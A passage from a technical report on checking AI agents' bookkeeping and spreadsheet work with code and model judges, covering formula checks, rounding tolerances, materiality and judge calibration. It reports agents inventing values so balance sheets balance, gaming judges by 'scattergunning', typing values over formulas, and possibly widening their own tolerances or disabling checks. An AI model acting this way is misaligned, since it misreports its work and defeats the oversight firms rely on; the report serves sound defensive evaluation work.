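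The method finds inconsistencies between formulas, but it doesn't show which formula is correct. In one timesheet, the top formula added four weeks of hours and the five below it left out the fourth week. The top formula was probably correct, so an agent that changed it to match its neighbours would spread the error to the whole column. The fingerprint also ignores the operation, so it is the same for =AVERAGE(B2:B4) as for =SUM(B2:B4).

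Barowy and colleagues tested the program on 70 workbooks and measured its *precision*, the share of flagged cells that contained errors. The average precision per workbook was 64.1% and the median was 100%, but these figures count a workbook as 100% if the program flagged nothing in it. Across all the workbooks, the program found 89 errors and raised 223 false alarms, a precision of 29%. CUSTODES, an earlier program that looks for suspicious formulas, found 52 errors and raised 1,816 false alarms.

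ExceLint's average recall was 62.1%. This is probably an overestimate, because the researchers used ExceLint's own display to help find the errors, and they expected experts to find more. Because ExceLint raises many false alarms, a pipeline should send the cells it flags to a judge instead of rejecting the workbook.

### Short ranges, typed constants and circular references

A single total has no neighbouring formulas to compare it with, but code can check for numbers that are next to the formula's range and not included in it. Excel has a rule for this, which should put a warning on the formula in B5 of the September sheet. ICAEW warns against relying on the rule to catch every case, for example when the cells being added contain formulas instead of typed numbers. A pipeline that knows where the table begins and ends can apply a stricter test by requiring the range to cover every row.

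A range of this kind affected a well-known 2010 economics paper, in which Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth falls sharply once public debt exceeds 90% of GDP. As Thorne and Collins recount, other researchers later found that an averaging formula had left out five countries. These researchers also disputed parts of the method.

Code can also find a number typed over a formula by listing every cell that should contain a formula and doesn't. The exception is easy to spot in a row of formulas, but for a single cell such as B5, someone has to specify which cells are inputs and which are results.

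A *circular reference* occurs when a formula depends on its own result, such as =SUM(B2:B5) in B5. Code can find one by following references from cell to cell and looking for a path that returns to its start. Excel warns a user who types such a formula, but an agent that writes the file through a library doesn't receive the warning. Some financial models contain circular references on purpose, for example when interest depends on a debt balance that includes the interest, so a pipeline may need a list of permitted ones.

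A workbook can also expose hidden data, even when all its numbers are right. Twelve of the incidents in Thorne and Collins's collection involved hidden or embedded data. In 2022 a spreadsheet from Britain's Ministry of Defence exposed the details of roughly 18,700 Afghan applicants through hidden rows. Code can easily list hidden rows and sheets before a file leaves the firm, but someone still has to decide whether the recipient should have them.

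### Comparing totals and changing inputs

Code can compare the workbook's total with a figure from another source. For example, if the ledger gives 600 for September's expenses and the workbook gives 500, code can flag the difference of 100. Nous Research's *Excel Author*, which adapts Anthropic's finance skills, specifies a sheet of such tests for every financial model, including whether the balance sheet balances and whether the parts add up to the reported totals.

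Tests inside the workbook can contain reference errors too. In one example from these instructions, a test labelled as checking the balance sheet subtracts cells on a sheet called "IS", the usual abbreviation for income statement, while a later example uses "BS". Repeating the important comparisons in separate code is safer.

Comparing the total with the ledger doesn't show whether the total is a formula or a typed number. If the agent types 600 into B5, the total still matches. To catch this, code can copy the workbook, change hosting from 300 to 400 and recalculate. A formula should now give 700, but a typed number stays at 600.

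Whether the test catches the error depends on which input it changes. When hosting rises by 100, the faulty =SUM(B2:B3) also rises by 100, from 500 to 600, so a test that checks only the size of the change would pass it.

| Check | =SUM(B2:B3) | Typed 600 |
|---|---|---|
| No error values | Pass | Pass |
| Total contains a formula | Pass | Fail |
| Total equals the ledger's 600 | Fail: 500 | Pass |
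| Hosting up 100, total up 100 | Pass: 500 to 600 | Fail: stays at 600 |
| Travel up 100, total up 100 | Fail: stays at 500 | Fail: stays at 600 |

The code should therefore change each input in turn and compare the complete total with the expected one. It should also keep the comparison with the ledger, because =SUM(B2:B4)+1000 responds correctly to every change. Barowy and colleagues found a similar unexplained +1000 in a financial spreadsheet. They did not count it as an error, because only the spreadsheet's author could have said whether it belonged there.

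Testing a spreadsheet by changing its inputs works well for sums because the right answer is obvious. For a complicated model, someone has to work out how the output should change. JPMorgan's 2012 risk model divided by a sum instead of an average, which understated the bank's risk. Its output could still change whenever an input did, so a test would have needed an independently calculated answer to catch the error.

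### Running formulas and judging the results

*Benchmark Dataset Generation and Evaluation for Excel Formula Repair with LLMs* (Singha, Aboah Boateng et al., 2025) describes how researchers at Microsoft combined code execution with a judge to build a set of formula-repair problems. They started with 59 problems from an Excel forum and had GPT-4o write similar ones. Each problem contained a table, a user's request, a faulty formula and a corrected one. Code ran both formulas and kept the problem only if the faulty one returned the intended error value and the corrected one returned no error.

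This left 1,095 problems. A language model then judged whether each correction did what the user had asked. It accepted 618 (56%) and rejected the other 477, even though they had run exactly as required. The acceptance rate ranged from 85% for problems with #DIV/0! (244 of 287) to 27% for those with #VALUE! (64 of 241).

The judge made mistakes as well. Two members of the team reviewed 24 of the problems, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two reviewers scored 0.60 with each other, and each scored 0.42 with the judge. The paper's conclusion has 0.25 for the judge, with no explanation for the difference. In one case the judge accepted a price column containing the word "Three", which both reviewers considered unrealistic.

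The same study measured how often a repair runs but gives the wrong answer. Of GPT-4.1's repairs to the original forum problems, 65% ran without an error value and 41% returned the correct result. More than a third of the repairs that would have passed a scan for error values were therefore wrong. On the generated problems, which were easier, 96% ran and 80% were correct. The forum sample is small and the model dates from early 2025, so these figures do not measure current agents.

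SheetBrain (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026), an agent that answers questions about spreadsheets and edits them, uses both kinds of check as it works through three stages. First, a model summarises the workbook and picks out the parts that matter for the task. It then writes Python code, runs it and uses the results or error messages to decide what to do next. Finally, a model acting as judge receives a preview of the workbook, the reasoning, the execution logs and the proposed answer. It goes through a checklist and returns pass or fail, with a confidence score. If the answer fails, the agent repeats the second stage using the judge's comments.

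The researchers removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. Removing the summary lowered accuracy on their own test by 3.3 percentage points, or two of its 61 questions, and removing the judge had a similar effect. Running code mattered more, as accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1% when they replaced the Python environment with a fixed format for calling tools.

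## How must an invariant be encoded to work in practice?

A developer who encodes the rule that a balance sheet must balance has to specify which balance sheet, date and currency the rule applies to, because the program lacks the context an accountant would have. If the developer leaves any of these out, the check can reject correct books or accept wrong ones, even though the invariant itself is true.

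### Writing down what the check compares

For the September books, a complete version of the check might look like this:

| Part of the check | Setting |
|---|---|
| Entity | The firm itself, without any company it owns |
| Date | The end of 30 September |
| Currency and unit | Euros, counted in cents |
| Accounts | Every account in the ledger |
| Signs | Debits positive, credits negative |
| Rule | The balances add up to 0 |
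| Tolerance | 0 cents |

A check that works from a fixed list of accounts can reject correct books. If a client pays 500 in advance and the agent correctly opens a new liability account for it, the check leaves that account out. Agentic FinSearch's *XBRL Validation Pipeline*, the documentation of an agent that answers financial questions, describes a real case involving Tesla, whose balance sheet has a category called temporary equity between liabilities and equity. When the check left this category out, the two sides of the accounting equation differed by 0.2% although the figures were valid. The developers added the category to the equation and set it to zero for companies that don't have it.

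If a figure is missing, a developer might calculate it from the others, for example by taking liabilities as assets minus equity. The check that assets equal liabilities plus equity then can't fail, because the code has made the two sides equal.

Inconsistent signs cause errors because some systems store September's expenses as 600 and others as −600. Code that subtracts them from the revenue of 4,000 gets a profit of 3,400 in the first case and 4,600 in the second. The European Union's banking regulator describes validation rules for banks' reports that include separate sign checks, which require certain cells to be positive or negative (EBA, 2024). Running a sign check first makes it easier to tell a wrong sign from a wrong amount.

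Amounts also need exact arithmetic. By default, most programming languages store 0.10 as a binary fraction, which can only approximate it. As a result, 0.10 + 0.20 gives 0.30000000000000004, and a test for equality with 0.30 fails. A small tolerance would hide the problem, but storing whole cents or using a decimal number type is cleaner. The number of decimal places depends on the currency, since the yen has none and the Kuwaiti dinar has three.

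Unlike the balance rule, a check on one particular amount needs an outside figure to compare against, and that figure should come from a source the agent did not write. Agentic FinSearch takes it from companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in which each figure is tagged in a machine-readable format called XBRL. The system breaks a claim such as "Apple's Q3 2024 gross profit was $28.3 billion" into six parts: the company, the accounting concept, the period, the unit, the context (such as a business segment) and the value. Code then looks up the same item in the filing and compares the two values.

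The weak point is the labelling. If a claim about a quarter is labelled as a full-year claim, the code compares it with the wrong number. The system also misses any claim that the agent doesn't report to it. So far it covers only three filings from 2023 (Apple, Microsoft and Tesla).

### Four results instead of two

Sometimes a check cannot sensibly return pass or fail. Checks in Agentic FinSearch therefore have four possible results, which correspond to pass, fail, not applicable and not enough information. One check divides current assets by current liabilities. Banks usually don't report current assets separately, so for them the check is not applicable. If the system doesn't have the company's filing, the result is not enough information.

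If a check could only pass or fail, the code would have to count these cases as one or the other. Counting them as fails would raise false alarms, but counting them as passes would be worse, because the books would appear to have passed a test that never ran. When information is missing, the pipeline should try to get it or ask a person. Technical failures such as timeouts are different, and the "error" result described earlier is still useful for them.

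Someone also has to decide when a check applies. In the EBA system, a bank marks which tables it has filed, and a rule that compares two tables runs only if the bank has marked both. A bank could therefore avoid a rule by not marking a table, so the design lets the receiving software replace the bank's list with its own if the software knows which tables the bank has to file. An agent pipeline needs the same precaution, because an agent could switch off the bank check if it were allowed to declare that the firm has no bank account.

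A report may contain enough figures to start a calculation but not enough to complete it, and this can be hard to detect in code. XBRL International, which maintains the XBRL format, warns that its own check of totals can raise false alarms in this situation. It advises regulators who run open reporting systems not to require reports with zero inconsistencies.

### How much difference can rounding explain?

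Published reports usually give figures in thousands or millions, and correctly rounded figures may not add up. In an example from XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* (2022), customers owe a company €12,141,123 and it has €45,441,321 in cash, for a total of €57,582,444. In millions, the report shows 12.1 and 45.4, which add up to 57.5, but the correctly rounded total is 57.6. The older XBRL check required the rounded figures to add up exactly, so it wrongly flagged such reports. The new version, finalised in February 2023, allows for rounding.

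The size of the allowance follows from how rounding works. Rounding to the nearest unit changes a figure by at most half a unit. If a report lists *n* items, rounding can therefore move their sum by at most *n*/2 units. Rounding the total can add another half unit in the opposite direction, so:

*|sum of rounded items − rounded total| ≤ n/2 + 1/2 = (n + 1)/2 units*

For two items the limit is 1.5 units. The figures are in whole units, so the largest acceptable difference is 1. In the EBA's example, the items are 1,499 and 1,502, which sum to 3,001. A reported total of 3,000 therefore passes, while 2,999 fails.

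XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1* (2022) reaches the same result with intervals. The figure 1,499 could stand for anything from 1,498.5 to 1,499.5, and 1,502 for anything from 1,501.5 to 1,502.5, so the exact total is between 3,000 and 3,002. A reported total of 3,000 passes because it stands for 2,999.5 to 3,000.5, which overlaps this range, but 2,999 fails because its interval ends at 2,999.5. Intervals also work when a report mixes levels of rounding, because each figure's interval extends half of its own rounding unit in either direction.

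The formula doesn't hold if a company cuts off the extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest unit. Each positive item can then lose almost a full unit, so the reported total can exceed the sum of the reported items by up to *n* − 1 units but can't be below it. XBRL software has to support both methods, and whoever runs the check must choose the one the report used.

For long lists, (*n* + 1)/2 is a generous limit because most rounding errors cancel out. A report with 99 items rounded to thousands gets a tolerance of 50,000, so a real error of 30,000 would pass. If the rounding errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is about √((*n* + 1)/12) units, or 2,900 here. A pipeline with access to the ledger can avoid the problem by checking that the exact amounts add up with no tolerance and that each rounded figure is within half a unit of its exact value.

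The tolerance also depends on the accuracy that the report declares. DNB's *Adjusting accuracy in XBRL reporting files* (2025), a notice from the Dutch central bank, changed the declared accuracy of most reports from the nearest thousand to the nearest ten thousand so that the EBA's rules would fail less often. For two items and a total, this raises the tolerance from 1,500 to 15,000. In an agent pipeline, the developer should fix the accuracy in advance, because an agent could widen its own tolerance by declaring its figures accurate only to the nearest million. XBRL's check catches crude cases of this. It raises an error if a report declares 1,100,000 accurate to the nearest million, because rounding to the nearest million would give 1,000,000.

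### Why a percentage makes a poor tolerance

Many developers instead set the tolerance as a percentage, such as 1% of the total. For a total of 8 billion, that is 80 million. If the report lists ten items in millions, rounding can explain a difference of at most 5.5 million, so a 1% tolerance allows errors more than ten times as large.

A percentage tolerance can be too strict for small totals. Amounts of 3.4 and 4.4 million add up to 7.8 million, which a report in whole millions shows as 3, 4 and 8. The reported total is 1 more than the sum of the reported amounts because of correct rounding, but a 1% tolerance allows a difference of 0.08, so the check raises a false alarm.

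A wide tolerance can also hide a mistake in the rule. With a tolerance of 1%, Tesla's figures would have passed the equation without temporary equity, and the developers might never have noticed the missing category. Agentic FinSearch uses a much smaller tolerance of 0.01% of the expected value or 0.005, whichever is larger. A percentage makes more sense for ratios, which have no natural smallest unit, than for sums of money, where 0.01% of 8 billion still allows an error of 800,000.

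### Rounding and materiality

An error may be too large for rounding to explain and still too small to matter. Accountants call an error *material* if a reasonable person relying on the report would probably consider it important. As a rule of thumb, many companies and auditors have treated errors below 5% as not material.

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts a percentage as a first step but not as the whole test. In its example, errors overstate a company's net income by 4%, and management concludes that they don't matter because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The staff disagree, because a small error can turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, breach the terms of a loan or increase managers' bonuses. Suppose the September firm needs a monthly profit of 3,400 to qualify for a loan and its true profit is 3,350. Leaving out a bill for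 50 overstates the profit by only 1.5%, but it makes the firm appear to qualify.

Netting errors against each other doesn't solve the problem either. If a company overstates its revenue and expenses by the same amount, its profit is right, but under the bulletin, the accounts are still misleading if the revenue error is material. Small errors can also become material together or over several years, and deliberate ones may be unlawful even if immaterial. The bulletin gives the SEC staff's views and is not a formal rule, but its reasoning applies to any threshold a developer might put into code.

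A pipeline should therefore treat tolerance and materiality as separate settings. The tolerance determines whether there is an unexplained difference, and a later step determines how serious it is. The EBA rules work roughly this way, since each rule has a severity and a failure either blocks the report or only triggers a warning. Code can also detect some serious cases the firm has listed in advance, such as a profit that becomes a loss. Recognising the rest takes someone who knows how the firm and its lenders will use the figures.

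### Fifteen rules and thirty rules

Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, measured how much the choice of rules and tolerance matters. The benchmark uses the annual accounts of 43 large American companies, taken from their XBRL filings. When a filing lacked a figure that the benchmark needed, Panda calculated it from the others in a way that made the clean accounts balance exactly. Panda then made wrong copies by changing one figure in each, up or down at random, mostly by between 0.5% and 20%. The resulting 1,985 sets of accounts include 43 clean ones and 1,942 with an error.

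Fifteen rules, with a tolerance of 0.01%, found 52.8% of the errors and raised no false alarms:

| Seeded error | Wrong accounts | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures within a statement do not add up | 516 | 160 | 31% |
| Two statements disagree | 738 | 738 | 100% |
| This year's and last year's figures disagree | 516 | 73 | 14% |
| One figure changed to test sensitivity to size | 172 | 55 | 32% |

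The rules found every disagreement between statements because they covered those relationships directly. At this tolerance, the size of the error made almost no difference. The rules caught a 0.5% change in a figure they covered but missed a 20% change in one they didn't. Raising the tolerance reduced recall to 38.6% at 1% and 21.5% at 5%, with no benefit, because there were no false alarms to remove.

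The lack of false alarms is less impressive because Panda chose rules that held exactly in the clean accounts and had calculated some of the figures to fit those rules. They would probably raise some false alarms on filings taken directly from companies.

Panda then extended the set to thirty rules. Recall rose to 100%, but the rules also rejected all 43 clean accounts. One example of the kind of rule that caused these false rejections equates a company's cash flow from investing with its spending on buildings and equipment, even though that cash flow also includes acquisitions and sales of investments. The two can differ by more than 1,000% in correct accounts.

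Panda presents the result as a trade-off that requires understanding context. Part of the trade-off comes from the encoding, because the added rules were not invariants for accounts with missing lines. If the rules had returned "not enough information" whenever a component was missing, they would have raised no false alarms. They might not have caught any more errors in this data, but they could start working once someone supplied the complete accounts.

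### The same mistake in language models

Panda also gave 105 of these accounts, 43 clean and 62 wrong, to language models. The sample leaves out cases where the changed figure did not appear in the text the models received. The whole benchmark has 119 such cases, which Panda labels "not enough information". The prompt listed the relationships to check step by step, with an instruction to ignore rounding differences of up to one unit.

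| Checker | Recall | False alarms on clean accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen rules | 51.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Seven other models | 100% | 100% |

The seven models that rejected everything were GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 also rejected at least 95% of the clean accounts, bringing the total to nine of the fourteen models.

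Panda reviewed GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that in 39 of them the model had correctly calculated a real difference. For Cisco, it added cash, money owed by customers and inventory to get $18.2 billion, while the reported current assets were $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion consisted of items that the shortened accounts did not list, such as prepaid expenses. A calculator would have produced the same difference and would not have shown that items were missing.

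The prompt probably contributed, because it asked whether exactly those three items add up to total current assets. The models applied a false rule, much as the thirty-rule program did. Panda wrote a second prompt that warns about missing items but did not test it on the models. The prompt may not fully explain the rejections, though, since MiniMax M2.5 also rejected all the clean accounts without a checklist.

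Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was partly due to how the test altered the figures. Changing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions, and the model's explanations sometimes mentioned the unusual decimals. When Panda rounded the changed figures to whole millions, the model's recall fell to 79.0%, still with no false alarms. Qwen 3 235B fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 66.1%. Panda did not test the other models on rounded figures.

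These results come from one main prompt, and the models had no tools, so they could not look up the full filings. With only 43 clean accounts, a model that raised no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 8%. Developers have since released newer models, which this test did not cover. A firm should test again after an upgrade, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every clean account while the older Claude Sonnet 4 rejected none.

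### Testing the checks with seeded errors

Developers can test their own checks in the same way before they rely on them. They start with books that they know are correct, change one thing at a time and write down the result that the check should give. Many of the encoding mistakes described above would show up in a short list of cases:

| Change to a correct case | Expected result |
|---|---|
| No change | Pass |
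| Raise one balance by one cent | Fail |
| Add a liability account with a correct entry | Pass |
| Reverse the sign of the expenses | Fail |
| Remove the bank statement | Not enough information |
| Items of 1,499 and 1,502 with a total of 3,000 | Pass |
| The same items with a total of 2,999 | Fail |

The last two cases lie on either side of the rounding limit. Without them, a developer could set the tolerance ten times too high and every other test would still pass.

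FinVerBench's problems suggest some precautions for larger tests. The developer should confirm that each seeded error reaches the check and looks like a real one, with the same rounding as the figures around it. It is also better to report recall for each type of error, because the average depends on the mix of types. If FinVerBench had contained equal numbers of its four error types, the same fifteen rules would have had a recall of about 44% instead of 52.8%.

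The test also needs many sets of correct books. If a check raises no false alarms on *n* sets, a standard estimate (the Wilson interval) puts the upper limit of its true false-alarm rate at about 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), with 95% confidence. The limit is 8.2% for 43 sets, and a developer would need about 380 sets to bring it below 1%.

Single random changes are easier to catch than many real misstatements. Someone who inflates revenue may also adjust costs to keep the margins plausible. Some seeded cases should therefore contain two or more errors that hide each other.

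### Deriving checks from labelled examples

A developer who already has a collection of correct and wrong outputs can also use it to find new rules. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, automate this search. A language model reads examples labelled as correct or wrong and writes several small sets of checks in Python. The program runs each set on the examples and gives it a score:

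*score = F1 + α × exploration − β × number of checks + γ × feasibility*

F1 combines precision and recall to measure how well the verdicts match the labels, and the paper reports it on a scale from 0 to 100. The exploration term favours sets that the search has rarely tried to improve. Feasibility is 1 if the set correctly classifies more than half of the correct outputs and more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise, so sets that accept or reject everything score 0. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each term counts.

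The program picks the highest-scoring set and shows a model some of the examples that the set misjudged. The model describes the set's loopholes and the rules that are too strict. In a second call, the model uses this criticism to write up to three revised sets. The cycle runs 20 times. The final sets contained between one and six checks.

The researchers tested the method on mathematics problems, programming, function calling (choosing and using software tools) and following instructions. The table shows the best result for each task, and how the same checks did on answers from another model:

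| Task | Examples | F1 of first set | F1 of final set | F1 on another model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| Programming | 182 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| Function calling | 240 | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| Following instructions | 300 | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

Some searches achieved much less. On programming, Claude Haiku 4.5 did not improve on its first set. The scores for the final sets are probably too high, because they come from the examples that guided the search. The other model's answers are a better test, though they are still responses to the same questions.

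Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also let GPT-4.1 run the finished checks on its drafts. Its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on following instructions and from 36.7% to 43.3% on mathematics, but only from 61.7% to 63.3% on function calling.

The checks are not fully deterministic in practice, because a language model first extracts the fields they read. One mathematics check compares the answer with a "reference answer" field. If the task does not supply that reference answer, the model has to produce it, so the check has no independent value to compare against.

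The search can also find rules that only correlate with wrong answers. One of the final mathematics checks rejects any solution in which the word "try" appears twelve times or more. Rambling solutions may well be wrong more often, but a correct solution can also contain the word that many times. The researchers did not test the method on accounting. A firm using it on ledgers would need someone to read each rule and decide whether it is an invariant, which can block the work, or only a warning sign, which should send the ledger to a judge.

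## What can a judge catch that code cannot, and how reliable is it?

Suppose the September books have passed every check against the bank statement and the invoices, but the laptop is still in an expense account. The code missed the mistake because it compared only the amount, the date and the supplier. Anyone who reads the invoice can spot it, because the correct account depends on what the firm bought.

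*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) gives a larger example from a test of AI agents on bookkeeping for fictional companies. A law firm had expensed $23,500 in outside lawyers' fees that it should have recorded as an asset, because it had paid them on behalf of clients and could recover them. The agent, which ran on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, found that the asset account and its supporting ledger both showed zero. It confirmed several other totals and reported that the accounts needed no adjustment. The asset account was at zero because of the error, and the agent never opened a document in the firm's files that determined how to treat the fees.

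### The questions that remain

| Question | How it could arise in September | What a judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the treatment fit the facts? | The agent records the laptop as an expense | The invoice and the firm's policy |
| Is an assumption plausible? | It depreciates the laptop over 30 years | The usual life of a laptop |
| Does the work answer the request? | The owner asks for profit by client and gets one total | The original request |
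| Does the source support the claim? | A real invoice for 300 turns out to be for the owner's home internet | The full text of the invoice |
| Is a difference well explained? | The agent calls a gap of 100 with the bank a "timing difference" | The October bank statement |

Agents make several of these mistakes in practice. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had agents build financial models in Excel and found that some balance sheets balanced only because the agent had filled in implausible, invented values. In one of the accounting tasks, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 of restricted donations because it treated a programme director's report as the donor's written authorisation. A provenance check that looks only for a supporting document could pass that entry.

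Code can answer part of some questions. For example, a program can search the October statement for a payment of 100 to the same travel company on 1 October, which would confirm the timing explanation. A rule is harder to write for an explanation such as "the client disputes part of the invoice", because the evidence may be in an email.

### What a written policy settles

As in the earlier example, a policy with a threshold of 1,000 lets code flag the laptop. But a rule this short gives wrong answers in other cases:

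- A repair for 1,200 passes the threshold, although a repair that only restores a machine is normally an expense.
- Ten chairs at 150 each cost 1,500 on one invoice, and the policy doesn't specify whether the threshold applies to the chair or to the invoice.
- A laptop that the firm bought to resell is an asset, but it belongs in inventory and not in equipment.

The firm can settle the case of the chairs by adding a sentence to the policy. The other two cases depend on what the invoice describes and what the firm plans to do with the item, so a judge still has to classify each purchase as "new item", "repair" or "goods for resale", and code then applies the threshold.

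The law firm, too, had a written method for deciding which costs to record as assets and which to expense. But the authorisation that determined how to treat the $23,500 was in a separate document about recovering costs. A program that applied only the general method could have reached the wrong answer, so someone also has to check for exceptions.

### How to build a judge

Developers get better results by asking a judge several narrow questions instead of one broad one. Accounting experts wrote an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria for each APEX-Accounting task. Each criterion had to cover one fact or judgement, make sense without the others, test only what the prompt asked for, and concern the final answer instead of the steps. For the law firm, one criterion was that the answer identified the lawyers' fees as a problem, and another was that it gave the total as $23,500.

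Krumdick and colleagues measured how detailed criteria affect a judge's agreement with human graders. When the judge gave a single quality score from 0 to 100, using a short guide by someone without financial training, its scores had a correlation of 0.20 with the human graders' scores. With a detailed scoring guide by a finance professional, the correlation rose to 0.63. The second guide was both narrower and more expert, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more.

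The judge also needs the evidence in a usable form. A large workbook may not fit into a model's input, and most of its cells are irrelevant to any one edit. *Finch* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on office workflows from finance, uses code to list every change the agent made to a file and every change in a reference solution. The code also includes the edited rows and columns, the first and last ten rows, and the first five columns, which usually contain the headings. The judge receives screenshots as well, because a list of cells leaves out charts and merged cells.

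For the laptop, the complete question might look like this:

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Question | Does this invoice describe a new item, a repair, or goods for resale? |
| Evidence | The invoice, the purchase request and the firm's policy |
| Answers | One of the three categories, or "cannot tell" |
| Required support | The exact words on the invoice, or a cell reference |

Because the judge must quote its evidence, code can check part of its work. If the judge quotes "14-inch laptop, new", a program can search the invoice for those words and reject the verdict if they aren't there. This catches invented evidence, though a judge can still quote a real line and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

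A judge has to guess when a document is missing unless it can answer "cannot tell". Many models in FinVerBench rejected correct accounts because the shortened statements left out some of the items in a total. The option also helps with borderline cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran Jev, a model that returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion, five times over the same graded chemistry answers. In one set-up, Jev's verdict changed at least once for 2.9% of the cases, all of which had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A developer could remove most of the unstable verdicts by converting probabilities in that range to "cannot tell".

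### Calibrating it on labelled cases

Before relying on a judge, the developer should compare its verdicts with human verdicts on a set of examples. The set needs to include correct work as well as seeded errors, so that the comparison also measures false alarms.

For APEX-Accounting, three experts independently marked 1,687 criteria across 120 agent runs, and the majority decided each label. The team then tested ten judges with the same grading prompt. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, an inexpensive open-weight model, did as well as Claude Opus 4.8, so an expensive judge isn't always necessary.

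*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes how to create more test cases from existing ones. A program changes an answer so that the correct verdict flips, and the judge's verdict should flip too. The program also changes the answer's wording, layout or length, which should leave the verdict the same. In the laptop example, replacing "new laptop" with "laptop repair" should change the category, but moving the line to the bottom of the invoice should not.

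Fixing one weakness in a judge can make another worse. Mercor (2026), the company behind APEX-Accounting, adjusted a judge for a related test so that it would stop giving credit for "scattergunning", where an agent offers many answers to raise the chance that one is right. Its researchers labelled 1,407 items by hand and kept 354 of them for the final test. The judge became much better at detecting the tactic, but its false negative rate, the rate at which it fails items that deserved a pass, rose from 5.3% to 8.0%. Mercor accepted this increase, but it might be too high for a firm that has to review every rejected entry by hand.

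### How often do judges agree with people?

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares code and a judge directly. It has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs, including office software, and code that inspects each program's final state. For 120 completed tasks, people decided whether the agent had succeeded. The code's verdict matched theirs on 113 tasks, and the judge's matched on 95.

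The judge first read the agent's log to pick out the relevant steps, then examined screenshots from those steps and could request more. But some errors are almost invisible in a screenshot. An agent might type two values into one cell instead of two adjacent cells, or change a setting in a panel that is partly closed. The code reads the cell's contents or the setting directly, so it detects the difference.

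This comparison favours code in two ways. The researchers left out 17 tasks with criteria that code could not settle, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. They also repaired the code beforehand, when it agreed with people only 85.2% of the time. To find the faults, they ran 450 simple practice tasks and compared the code's verdicts with a language model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the code was wrong on 76 of them. An automated process then repaired 68 of the 76. So a judge that is less accurate than the code can still help developers find mistakes in the code.

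In APEX-Accounting, the judge agreed with the experts on 97.1% of the criteria:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: met | 799 | 21 |
| Experts: not met | 28 | 839 |

The judge therefore caught 96.8% of the unmet criteria and wrongly failed 2.6% of the met ones. Any two of the three experts agreed on 92.8% of the criteria on average. These figures don't show that the judge is better than an expert, because the researchers compared the judge with the experts' majority vote, which removes many individual slips.

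*Finch* contains 172 workflows, many based on spreadsheets and emails from Enron. People marked each result as a pass or a fail, and GPT-5-mini did the same as judge. The two agreed on 90.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's workflows and 82.1% of GPT 5.1 Pro's. However, people had failed 12 of the 50 Claude workflows that the judge passed, or about a quarter, and the share was similar for GPT 5.1 Pro. For a firm that uses whatever the judge accepts, that share matters more than the overall agreement.

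The human labels also contain mistakes. Dong and colleagues found cases where an agent replaced formulas with typed values, and the judge noticed but the people looking at the spreadsheet did not. In other cases, the judge was too strict and failed harmless replacements of the same kind.

### Why these percentages are not comparable

| Study | What one verdict covers | What the judge worked from | Agreement |
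|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | A whole task | The agent's log and screenshots | 79% |
| Benchek and colleagues | One criterion | The final answer and an expert's criterion | 97% |
| Dong and colleagues | A whole workflow | File changes and a reference solution | 82% and 90% |

A verdict on a whole task has more opportunities to go wrong than a verdict on one criterion. In OpenComputer, the judge agreed with people on 92.2% of the individual checks, which is much closer to the accounting result than its 79% for whole tasks. If each accounting verdict had an independent 97.1% chance of being right, the chance that all the verdicts on a task with about 14 criteria were right would be:

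*0.971¹⁴ ≈ 0.66*

About one task in three would then contain at least one wrong verdict. Real errors probably cluster in the harder tasks, so the true share is likely lower.

Agreement also depends on how many outputs are wrong. In Finch, human evaluators marked 75% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's workflows as failures, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them 75% of the time. For GPT 5.1 Pro, the same judge would have agreed 62% of the time. This difference may explain part of the gap between 90% and 82% agreement.

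The most important difference for a live pipeline is how much of the answer the judge already has. An expert had already worked out how to treat the lawyers' fees and written the expected total into a criterion, so the accounting judge only had to compare the agent's text with it. Finch supplies a complete reference solution. A firm closing its books in September has neither, because nobody has done the work yet. The 97% therefore measures how well a model applies an expert's criteria, and a judge that has to decide the accounting treatment itself will probably do worse.

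### Leniency towards a model's own work

If the same model writes the entries and judges them, it may pass its own mistakes. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that code could verify, such as whether a text contains commas or whether a program passes a given test. That gave them the right answer for every criterion. For each judge they calculated:

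*self-preference = miss rate on its own work / average miss rate on unrelated models' work*

A judge scores 1 if it is equally lenient with its own work and other models' work, and 1.5 if it wrongly passes 6% of the failed criteria in its own work and 4% in other models' work.

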